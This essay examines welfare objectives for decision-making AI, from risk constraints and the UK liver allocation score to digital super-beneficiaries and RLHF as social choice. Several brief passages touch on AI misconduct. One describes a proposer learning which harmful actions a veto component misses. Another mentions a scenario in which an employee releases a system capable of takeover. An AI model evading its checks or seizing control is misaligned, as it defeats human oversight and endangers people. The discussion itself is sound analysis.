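Rounding small risks to zero works well for a driver but less well for a system that decides for everyone. Suppose a compulsory vaccine would save a million lives but carries a one-in-ten-million risk of death for each of the billion people who receive it. On average it would kill 100 people, so a system with a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives must refuse to give it. A doctor who considers one patient at a time may give it, because each risk rounds to zero. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as an agent takes more risks, so that nobody can divide a certain killing into many permitted steps, but this would eventually stop the doctor too.

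Coarser rounding for large decisions creates a worse problem. If *n* is 250, the expected 100 deaths round to zero and the system may vaccinate everyone. But it may also kill 100 chosen people with certainty if the benefits are large enough, because the expected number of deaths is the same. A better solution may be to let people accept the risk for themselves, so that only risks imposed without consent count as violations. This permits voluntary but not compulsory vaccination.

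The rule can also give a system a reason not to find things out. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is aiming a 100-chamber revolver at Amber, with exactly one chamber loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If the bullet is in any other chamber, pulling only frightens her and not pulling does nothing. The 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, so Ronnie should pull. But if he knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would have a duty not to pull, and if he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to pull.

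This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you should do something whether or not a certain fact is true, you should do it without knowing whether it is. Barrington accepts the violation because some risks are too low to trigger the constraint but high enough for the benefits to matter.

But suppose that 1,000 people die if chamber 1 is loaded and Ronnie doesn't pull the trigger. If he checks the chamber first, he won't pull the trigger, whatever he finds, and the expected number of deaths is 10. If he pulls it without checking, the expected number is 0.01. Under his rule, he should therefore not check. A system planning a population policy could have the same reason to avoid learning which people it would harm.

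These problems are less serious for a ban on forced sterilisation than for a ban on killing. A health service will inevitably cause some accidental deaths, but it rarely risks sterilising someone without their consent, so an absolute ban on forced sterilisation would rule out few policies that people want.

Training a system to obey the constraint is a separate problem. Barrington suggests punishing it for taking an unacceptable risk even when the outcome is good. For example, it would be punished for giving a patient a painkiller that cured a headache but had a 50% chance of killing them. Alternatively, one part of the system could propose actions and another could veto those that are too risky. He expects the first part to stop proposing actions that the second will reject. But the first part could also learn which harmful actions the second fails to recognise, and a policy that lowers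 births through rents or persuasion would be among the harder ones to spot.

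## Giving resources to whoever gains the most from them

A system can decide who lives without controlling births, for example by allocating donor organs. Hospitals rarely have enough organs, and one option is to give each one to the patient who would gain the most from it. If everyone's gains count equally, this maximises total welfare. Health services already use versions of this rule, so we can see how it affects people before asking how it would affect people and machines together.

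### Quality-adjusted life years

To compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, health economists measure the benefits of both in quality-adjusted life years. A year in full health counts as 1, a year in worse health counts as a fraction, and being dead counts as 0. The fraction depends on factors like how much pain the person is in and how well they manage daily tasks. Giving someone ten more years at 0.8 is worth 8 quality-adjusted life years, and so is raising someone from 0.4 to 0.8 for twenty years.

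Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this adjustment gives disabled people lower priority. Suppose two patients will die without treatment and would each live ten years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and the scale rates that patient's life at 0.7. Saving the wheelchair user is worth 7 and saving the other patient 10, so the planner saves the other patient, although both stand to lose the rest of their lives. A prioritarian who agreed that the disability lowers welfare would give the wheelchair user's years extra weight, which might reverse the choice.

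### The UK's liver score

The UK allocates many of its donated livers by a simpler measure, years of survival regardless of their quality. Livers used to go to transplant centres by region, and each centre estimated which of its patients needed one most, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced a national scheme that offers most livers from brain-dead donors to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. In simulations described in *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, ranking patients by the years they would gain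 served both aims.

The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. From these it predicts how long the patient would live with the liver and how long without a transplant, and subtracts the second figure from the first. But it looks only five years ahead, because the developers did not have longer follow-up data readily available. Two invented patients show how much that matters:

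| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| Younger | 3 years | 30 years | 27 years | 2 years |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years.

Real patients show the same pattern. Among people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit, median predicted survival without a transplant is 263 days for those aged 60 or over and 861 days for those aged 25 to 49, even though their liver disease is equally severe on standard scales. With a transplant, the predictions are almost identical, at 1,599 and 1,573 days out of a possible 1,826. The older group's median score is therefore nearly double the younger group's.

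Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mainly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, since nearly everyone who gets one is expected to survive for most of the five years. NHS Blood and Transplant adopted the score to consider benefit as well as need, but it turned out to rank patients largely by need.

Younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer for a liver transplant than patients over 60, according to NHS figures cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits for younger patients*. Younger patients already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, so the score did not create the whole gap.

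Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the scoring system in three years, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that Trivedi's claim was too strong, but they don't show that younger patients were treated fairly, because they leave out how many younger patients were waiting and how ill they were.

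The effect on deaths is also mixed. Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list deaths fell in the scheme's first two years, with no harm to survival after transplants. Later figures are less encouraging. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the yearly share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list has ranged from 6% to 12% since 2018. Before the scheme it was 10% to 11%.

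### What a better model would fix

Some of the score's faults are prediction errors. In a letter to the Lancet, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) described adding cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease and running the score again. The model predicted that a patient with a small cancer would survive about twice as long without a transplant as the same patient without cancer, which made a liver offer less likely. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the error arose because the developers fitted separate models to the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways.

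Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in a reply. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, according to a reader's summary below the article by Narayanan and colleagues. This argument could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't make it plausible that cancer prolongs life. NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the model in October 2022, partly to correct this problem.

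The five-year limit would be a fault even if every prediction in the table of two patients were accurate. The older patient would still come first, because the score maximises years gained within five years, whereas the stated aim was to maximise total years gained. A patient group warned about this in 2015, three years before the scheme began.

Extending the limit would bring the score closer to its aim, but it would also move livers from older patients to younger ones. Whether that is fairer depends on the objective, which more accurate predictions can't determine. Suppose that without a transplant, a 30-year-old will die at 33 and a 65-year-old will die at 66. A maximin rule applied to whole lives would give the liver to the younger patient. If the rule considers only the time each patient has left, the older one is worse off and gets the liver.

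Counting only survival also leaves out how ill patients are while they wait. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations ask the service to count quality of life and look beyond five years. One patient they quote waited more than three years for a liver and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa. Suppose both patients in the table have a quality of life of 0.3 while they wait and 0.9 after a transplant. Within the five-year limit, the younger patient then gains 3.6 quality-adjusted years (4.5 − 0.9) and the older patient gains 4.2 (4.5 − 0.3), so the gap shrinks from 2 years to 0.6. Adjusting for quality of life favours patients whose misery a transplant would end and disadvantages those with a disability that would remain.

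The scheme may soon change. A draft official review recommends a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life and a right of appeal. It also recommends that age not enter the score as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support, which represents people with a liver disease usually diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomed the draft in its September 2025 statement, *NLOS*. In late 2025 the old scheme was still running, and NHS Blood and Transplant was still evaluating what changes the review required.

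### Utility monsters

In 1974 Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that always gains far more welfare from a resource than others lose by giving it up. A planner who maximises total welfare must give the monster everything. Nozick thought it unacceptable that we should "all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". The benefits of a liver transplant are more limited, since no patient can use a thousand livers or gain a thousand times as much from one as another patient does.

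Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life. But he noted that a large enough population raises the same problem without such a life, and we can easily imagine millions of times as many people.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make utility monsters real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting welfare from resources, and they describe nine ways to create one. The simplest is to make it need fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, and anyone with spare hardware could copy them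 almost at once.

They might also enjoy more intense pleasure. Evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal can improve those chances as much. Engineers wouldn't have to keep that imbalance. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, they could also build minds whose wants are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. Some of these ways to increase welfare depend on a particular theory of it, but needing few resources to live is an advantage on nearly all theories.

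All this assumes that digital minds can have welfare, which is an open question. If they can, non-utilitarians face the problem too. Suppose a government taxes an automated economy to pay a basic income to everyone, including digital minds. If all payments are equal and the digital population grows quickly, each payment eventually falls below what a human needs to live. If the government instead pays for equal benefits, most of the money goes to digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year.

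### Replacing humans one at a time

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with them would produce a thousand times as much welfare from the same resources. In a world where 100 humans use all the resources, each human could be replaced this way, one by one. If each replacement is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the best world contains no humans.

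Hong's claim is that every standard theory based on welfare leads here. We can check by setting each human's welfare at 100:

| Rule | 100 humans | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Mean | 100 | 10,000 |
| Prioritarian, with square roots | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Critical level of 5 | 9,500 | 9,995,000 |
| Maximin | 100 | 10,000 |

Prioritarianism reduces the gain from a thousandfold to a hundredfold, but the humans would still not get the resources. Even if welfare above the human level of 100 didn't count, ten lives at 100 would outweigh one.

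Maximin, which Hong doesn't discuss, reaches the same result differently. As long as one human remains, the lowest welfare is 100, so the first 99 replacements don't change the score and only the last one raises it. A planner following maximin would have no reason to start replacing people unless it could replace them all.

Hong describes an exception to this claim. On strong person-affecting views, a world can be better only if it is better for somebody, and nobody gains from being created. Replacement is therefore not an improvement on these views, but it is not a loss either, because the two worlds are unranked. Hong wants a theory on which replacement is a loss.

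The replacement argument is about which beings should exist. Distribution-sensitive rules protect humans better when the planner only has to divide resources among beings who already exist. If the planner divides resources between one human and one super-beneficiary that gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit, with no diminishing returns for either, maximising total welfare gives the human nothing. The square-root rule gives the human about 0.1% of the resources, a rule that adds up logarithms gives 50%, and maximin gives 99.9%, because the two are then equally well off.

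This protection weakens as the digital population grows. If there are a million super-beneficiaries for every human, the logarithmic rule still gives everyone the same amount, but humans together receive about a millionth of the total. Under maximin, they receive about a thousandth.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong's solution is to apply the prioritarian curve to groups instead of individuals. The score is

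*g*(total welfare of super-beneficiaries) + *g*(total welfare of humans),

where *g* rises and flattens as before. Extra super-beneficiaries now add welfare to a group that already has a great deal, so at some point replacing another human makes the world worse. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient and *g* is a square root, humanity's best share is about 0.1%. If *g* is a logarithm, it is half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

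That difference is a weakness, because the theory gives no basis for choosing a curve. The choice of groups matters just as much. The rule maximises total welfare if everyone belongs to one group, and it is ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group. Hong suggests that a group should count when membership helps to explain a large gap in welfare, but he also says that we should decide which groups count partly by asking which distributions seem right. That makes it hard to use the theory to show that humans deserve a share, if our belief that they do is part of the reason for counting them as a group.

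Dividing people into groups also raises the score automatically. With square roots, a single group with 1,000 units of welfare scores 31.6. If a government turns bald people into a despised minority by oppressing them slightly, leaving them with 499 units and everyone else with 500, the score rises to 44.7. To avoid this result, Hong treats worlds that contain different groups as unranked, so the oppression makes the world neither better nor worse. A world without humans might also be unranked against a shared world, unless humanity still counts as a group after it has died out.

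If Asim and Brandon are equally well off, which of them should get a chocolate bar may also depend on how happy their groups' ancestors were. Hong accepts this because it allows a group to be owed reparations even after its members have caught up with everyone else.

Hong is more worried by a case in which a few extremely rich royals live alongside an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the large population or create one more royal with an acceptable life. If *g* flattens fast enough, the rule favors creating the royal. Square roots and logarithms don't flatten fast enough, but −1/*x* does. Suppose ten royals each have a welfare of 100, for a total of 1,000. With −1/*x*, adding a royal at 50 raises the score by about 0.00005, while doubling the welfare of a million people at 1 raises it by only 0.0000005.

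The rule also does not protect individual humans from each other. It counts only humanity's total, so a person who was much better than the rest at turning resources into welfare could receive humanity's whole share.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't need a new theory. They compare three policies:

- A gives all resources to humans.
- B gives all resources to super-beneficiaries.
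- C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

C is about 99.99% as good as B in total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. They therefore recommend making C more likely and A and B less likely.

The 99.99% is simple arithmetic, but the 90% is a guess that depends on growth. A ten-thousandth of all resources equals what humanity has today only if the economy is 10,000 times larger. If the economy were 100 times larger, that share would leave people with 1% of what they have now.

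Making the arrangement last is also a problem. A planner who maximises total welfare still prefers B, since even the last 0.01% would produce more welfare if digital minds had it. Shulman and Bostrom say the harder task is to stop either side from trampling the other later. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement. They compare this to how societies protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, though they ask whether engineering a mind's consent is acceptable.

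The agreement would probably also need to limit copying. They point out that if people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would restrict human reproduction too, perhaps by requiring parents to show that they could support each child.

### Are utilitarians at AI companies a danger?

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), an essay, argues that people who want to maximise total welfare have too much influence over AI and might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. It calls this influence an insider threat and suggests that the US government should block it once AI can do most AI research. On this view, the compromise above confirms the danger because it gives AIs the cosmos and keeps humans in a terrarium.

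The essay gives little evidence for its claims about how common these views are. It says that "a large fraction" of people in AI development are utilitarians or lean that way, but gives no figure. Its two numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, and it cites no survey for either. He thinks roughly 10% of people working in the field would accept the end of humanity because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and roughly 5% because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. The 10% figure also doesn't measure utilitarianism, since someone could think AIs will be morally superior without wanting to maximise total welfare.

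The essay also lists marriages, friendships and jobs that connect senior staff at AI companies with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. These connections are evidence of who knows whom, and perhaps of shared interests, but they are poor evidence of what anyone would do if human survival were at stake. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

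Its argument about the objective is stronger. Nobody can control the future precisely, so a person who maximises total welfare may have to choose between protecting humanity and improving the chances of a vast digital population. In the example with 100 humans, raising the probability of the all-digital world by one percentage point is worth 100,000 units, ten times the combined welfare of all the humans. In a scenario in AI Frontiers, voters decide to keep AI under human control, but a utilitarian employee thinks this would harm future AIs too much and releases a system that can take over.

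Utilitarians have several replies, most of which Shulman and Bostrom discuss. One is that nobody should be certain of utilitarianism. A person who gives some weight to several moral theories has a reason to prefer policy C, which does well on more than one of them. But this depends on how the theories are combined. If each theory is weighted by its probability and by how much is at stake according to it, the enormous utilitarian totals can outweigh all other considerations, even for someone who thinks utilitarianism is probably false. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set some resources aside for humans.

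Bargaining is another reason to compromise, because people with different values can all do better by agreeing on C than by fighting over A and B. But each side's share depends on its power. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right", and the deal would stop protecting humans if they later lost their power.

A utilitarian could also give extra weight to the welfare of people who already exist. If super-beneficiaries turn resources into welfare a thousand times more efficiently than humans do, with no diminishing returns, any weight below 1,000 would leave existing people with nothing, and any weight above it would give them everything. On a stricter version, we have no reason to create new beings, and we have a reason not to if they would harm existing people. This protects humans only until super-beneficiaries exist, because they then count as existing beings too.

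These replies make a person attracted to utilitarianism less likely to gamble with human survival. They do much less to make total welfare a safe objective for a machine, because each lets something other than total welfare affect the decision, and a designer would have to build that in.

AI Frontiers proposes a different theory, Eigenism, in which each person weights others' welfare by how closely they are connected. Parents may then put their children before strangers, and humans may put other humans before AIs. But Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out that an AI working as someone's assistant or adviser could be closer to that person than a stranger on the other side of the world. And if an AI gains 1,000 times as much as a human from the same resources, it still has ten times as strong a claim to them when its welfare gets a hundredth of the weight of the human's.

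## Which welfare objectives today's AI systems follow

Language models already make choices that affect many people whose wishes conflict. Most developers handle this by training models on pooled human judgements. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method largely sidesteps the question of how to combine people's preferences. But the method still combines them somehow, so a trained model follows some rule even if nobody chose it.

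### From many judgements to one score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices from many people and fits a reward model to them. The reward model gives each response a score *r*, and σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) estimates the probability that an annotator prefers *y* to *z*, where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

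When annotators disagree, one set of scores has to represent all of them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, explains that the scores rank responses by win rate if data is unlimited and the reward model can give every response any score. A response's win rate is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to another response drawn at random. Ranking by win rate is the Borda rule, an 18th-century voting method. It tends to favour widely acceptable responses over divisive ones, and critics say it favours bland ones.

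Win rates match total welfare only if each step down a person's ranking reduces their welfare by the same amount, and that amount is the same for everyone. Win rates also depend on which responses are compared. Suppose 60% of annotators rank response A first and 40% rank it last, while 75% prefer B to C. The table gives each response's win rate against the others, before and after someone adds a paraphrase of C that everyone finds exactly as good as C.

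| Answer | A, B and C | With a paraphrase of C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | **60%** | 60% |
| B | 57.5% | **63.3%** |
| C | 32.5% | 38.3% |

Adding the paraphrase moves B into first place, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This matters because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy in the survey gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. If C and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, A wins again.

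Many developers first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. A 51–49 split then counts the same as a unanimous vote, and the scores rank responses by how many of these pairwise comparisons they win.

Real reward models are also less flexible than the ideal one, because the same parameters must score every response. The survey describes a proof that, in a simple class of reward models, the fitted scores can rank response A above response B even when every annotator prefers B. Total welfare, leximin and prioritarian rules never do this, so a reward model that does so doesn't follow any of them.

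Later training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher. With light optimisation (a strength of 1 in the standard formula), the model gives the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. With a strength of 50, this rises to 99.3%, and people who preferred the other answer almost never see it.

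Constitutional AI can reduce developers' reliance on annotators by having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. But the survey points out that the list of principles is itself a way of combining many people's preferences, and somebody still has to decide what happens when two principles conflict.

### Strong preferences count for little

The S-shaped curve is one reason training can miss the answer with the highest total welfare. In the standard model of choice, a user who gains 1 unit from an answer picks it 73% of the time, and a user who gains 10 units picks it almost every time. Their contributions to the win rate are therefore 23 and 50 percentage points above an even split, so a gain ten times as large has only about twice the influence.

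Aouad and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of weights. Under some assumptions about the data, RLHF gives more weight to the preferences of users whose choices are less predictable, so it discounts people who are sure what they want.

A proposed replacement, the sign estimator, fits the scores to the majority's choice on each pair, regardless of the majority's size. It recovers the ranking by average utility if users' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In tests on simulated users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the true average from 12% to 8% of comparisons.

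Without symmetry, the sign estimator can fail. In the earlier example, 70% of users gain 1 unit from an answer and 30% lose 10. Users pick this answer about 51% of the time, so the estimator also favours it, even though it lowers average welfare.

The survey also reports limits on how well any method can do with one comparison per person. Each user's welfare from an answer is between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably users pick the answer that is better for them. When η is large, every method has some population for which the best policy produces about η/2 times as much total welfare as the policy the method selects. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio is at least twice as large. The worst case grows as users become more reliable, because users who always pick the better answer reveal nothing about how much better it is.

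Nash learning from human feedback reaches the η/2 limit, so no method does better by this measure. (Despite its name, it is unrelated to Nash welfare.) It trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. In the example with the paraphrase, it selects A in both cases, because 60% of people prefer A to each alternative. A is the worst answer available for the other 40%, and the guarantee doesn't protect them because it covers only total welfare.

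### What one comparison cannot show

Suppose answer *x* is worth 10 to half of the users and 0 to the rest, and answer *y* is worth 5 to everyone. Both have a mean of 5, but *y* scores higher under maximin, the sum of square roots, and Nash welfare, which is zero for *x* because it multiplies the users' values.

If we ask each user to choose between *x* and *y*, half pick *x* and half pick *y*. We would get the same data if every user were indifferent, or if *x* were worth 5 to everyone and *y* were the divisive answer. Yet an egalitarian should choose *y* in the original case, be indifferent in the second and choose *x* in the third.

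In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove that asking different people about different pairs does not solve this problem. They describe each answer by a list of features and each person by a list of weights on those features. One comparison per person is enough to find the average of everyone's weights, because each choice points, on average, towards the chooser's own weights. A designer needs only that average to maximise total welfare, but an egalitarian rule depends on how widely people's weights vary, which the average doesn't reveal.

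An example shows why two comparisons per person are enough. Suppose that in one population, half of the users want long answers, half want short ones, and tone hardly matters. In another, half want formal answers, half want casual ones, and length hardly matters. Any single comparison can split both populations evenly. Suppose everyone then chooses first between a long and a short answer in the same tone, and second between a long, formal answer and a short, casual one. In the population that cares about length, everyone who picked the long answer the first time does so again. In the other, only about half do, because tone decides the second choice. A designer can then tell whether to look for a compromise on length or on tone.

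A single question can also be enough if it asks whether one answer is *much* better. This distinguishes the users in the original example, who all have strong preferences, from indifferent users. The survey mentions two other sources of information: which of three answers people pick as the best and how long they take to choose.

Some of the missing information may be easy to collect. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically discard annotators' identities, so 50 comparisons by one person look the same as one comparison each by 50 people. Keeping an anonymous label for each annotator would link their choices without asking any more questions.

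The proofs make the demanding assumptions that the designer can ask about any combination of features and that everyone's weights have the same overall magnitude. If some users care ten times as much as others, their choices between two answers don't show it, and even the result about total welfare no longer holds.

A designer who knows how preferences are distributed still has to choose an objective. Ge and colleagues consider mean utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, *x* scores 5 − 5 = 0 and *y* scores 5. But like the inequality penalty in an earlier example, this objective can fall when someone gains and nobody loses. If everyone starts at 0 and one person in five gains 10 units, the mean rises to 2 and the standard deviation to 4, so the score falls from 0 to −2. Nash welfare, which they also show how to approximate, doesn't have this fault when everyone's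 utility is positive.

Designers of organ-allocation rules often ask people which of two patients should come first. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* instead reports a survey about results for the whole system, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplants and equity. Each participant answered about 40 questions. When policies are scored by participants' averaged preferences, the current US policy achieves 66% of the score possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for those preferences achieves 95%. Averaging preferences can still favour a fairer distribution of hearts, because equity is one of the results that participants value.

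### Choosing the consequences first

Once a developer knows each person's preferences, they must choose which rule to apply to them. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a method that works for several rules. They describe a model by its "impact", a list of how much of each feature its choices deliver compared with choosing at random. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the person's weight on that feature. The developer can therefore search the possible impacts for the best one under the chosen rule, subject to any limits on who may lose, and then work out which model settings produce it.

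Suppose a system faces two kinds of question equally often, one that Ann and Bob disagree about and one that they agree about. Let *a* be 1 if the system always decides the first kind Ann's way, −1 if it always decides Bob's way, and 0 if it chooses at random. Let *b* be 1 if the system always does what both want on the second kind. Ann's welfare is 3*a* + *b* and Bob's is −2*a* + *b*.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | Ann | Bob | Total |
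| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Maximising the total leaves Bob worse off than random choices would. A floor of 0 prevents this by making the system decide the disputed questions Ann's way only 75% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor always works like giving extra weight to the welfare of the people it protects. Here, the system behaves as if Bob's welfare counted one and a half times as much as Ann's. Raising the floor as far as possible gives maximin.

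The method also applies to ordinary RLHF. If the questions in training and in use are the same, and the model chooses between answers with the probabilities its scores imply, it affects everyone's welfare as if it copied a randomly chosen annotator each time. When annotators always pick the option they prefer and all label equally often, this is a "random dictatorship", in which one randomly selected participant decides each question.

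Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much total welfare a random dictatorship loses in four sets of real choices. The margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question. The last column shows how often a model of one person's preferences correctly predicts that person's held-out choices.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average margin | Correct predictions |
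| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Who gets donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. But welfare varies less between participants than under RLHF or total-welfare maximization, at least when people choose consistently.

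The trolley problems ask which group of people or animals a vehicle should hit, and their results are the least reliable. The predictions are right for 60% of the two-way choices, which is only slightly better than guessing, and by another measure of accuracy they are worse than always giving each option a 50% chance.

The data on language model answers cover 2,387 annotators. Maximising the total, ordinary RLHF and the random dictatorship all leave some of them worse off than random choices would. Floors remove these losses but lower mean welfare, and higher floors lower it more. Most of this reduction comes from protecting a small number of annotators. Leaving one of them out of the data makes everyone else better off, which gives a developer a reason to recruit annotators who agree with each other. The floor would then protect everyone in the data, but the data would exclude the people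 it was meant to protect.

These calculations measure welfare by how much participants like the system's decisions. The food data, for example, come from 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme. The worst-off participant is the one who most dislikes the system's choices, and that person may never have gone hungry. A floor on participants' welfare would protect the people waiting for food or a kidney only if the participants cared enough about them, or if the designer measured those people's welfare directly.

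### Protecting groups

Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, an earlier attempt to protect the worst-off group of users. Wojtowicz and colleagues place it among methods that infer different types of preference and optimise over those types. The floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose can also protect groups, if the designer replaces a person's weights with a group's average weights.

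A floor on a group's average welfare is a weaker guarantee than a floor on each member's welfare. Four people with welfare of 5, 5, 5 and −5 have a mean of 2.5, so the group meets a floor of 0 even though one person is at −5. The result also depends on how the designer draws the groups, as it does in Hong's group prioritarianism.

Developers can avoid some conflicts by having a model use account settings and history to give different users different answers. But a person can belong to an age group, a language group and a profession at once, so a developer who trains a separate model for each group has to decide which one that person gets. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) investigates whether a single system can give each of these overlapping groups the best possible guarantee about its members' total welfare. Personalized answers would help with the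 choice between *x* and *y*, because the people who value *x* at 10 could have it while everyone else got *y*, but they don't help with a kidney, which only one patient can have.

### How models judge a fair share

Training on human judgements is only part of what shapes a model, so another way to find out what it values is to give it allocation problems. Models may be more impartial than people. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) observes that Rawls sought impartiality by hiding people's identities, and suggests that a language model, which has no class or childhood of its own, might approach it by combining the views of many different people. Neuman warns that the model might instead average the opinions in its training data, or repeat the language of fairness that its developers rewarded. An impartial model should at least make the same judgement when only the identities of the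 people involved change.

The most direct comparison with people is *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026), an audit that gave seven models the problems from an earlier experiment with 150 people. In each problem, the participant is one of four pirates who have divided ten items. One participant, for example, gets a trophy and a jacket, worth $73 to that pirate out of a total of $236, and has to say whether the share is acceptable. Other participants choose whether to keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. Each person answered ten questions, and each model answered the same questions in the same order, for about 1,500 answers per model.

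The researchers chose the divisions to meet different standards of fairness. A division is proportional if each of the four pirates gets at least a quarter of the total value, by their own valuation. The pirate with $73 has more than the required $59. A division is envy-free if no pirate prefers another's share. If another pirate got the diamond, the radio and the stone bust, which the first pirate values at $101, the division is not envy-free. Weaker standards allow slightly smaller shares or some envy, for instance envy that would end if one item were removed from the other pirate's share.

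The models' answers matched those of the corresponding people 55% to 67% of the time. No model could have matched everyone, because people disagreed with each other. More capable models didn't match people more often. The small model Phi-4-14B came closest at 67%, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, matched 61%.

People and models ranked the standards in roughly the same order, with envy-free divisions first, but the models were stricter. People accepted divisions that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. This strictness can be a problem when items can't be split. If two heirs want the same painting and there is nothing else to divide, no envy-free division exists, and rejecting every division helps neither of them.

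The swaps give some evidence about whether models maximise total welfare. When participants knew how much the other pirates valued the shares, every model took a mutually beneficial swap in more than 80% of the cases that offered one, compared with under 50% for people. But most models never made a swap that helped another pirate at their own expense, whereas a substantial fraction of people did. Someone maximising total welfare would make such a swap whenever the other pirate's gain exceeded their own loss.

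A designer can't infer from how a model bargains whether it would ignore total welfare as a planner dividing the items itself. The audit asked each model to judge its own share, and playing a pirate may prompt a model to answer selfishly. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which models allocating items to others gave more priority than people do to total welfare, and to improvements that leave nobody worse off.

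### Whether the reasons stay the same

Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, to see which standard they used. Another language model classified the reasoning, and a second classifier largely agreed. The standard depended mainly on the question. When the models saw only their own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, they checked in 75% to 100% of cases whether it was proportional. When they also saw everyone's shares and how the others valued them, they mostly checked for envy. When they could swap, they usually considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

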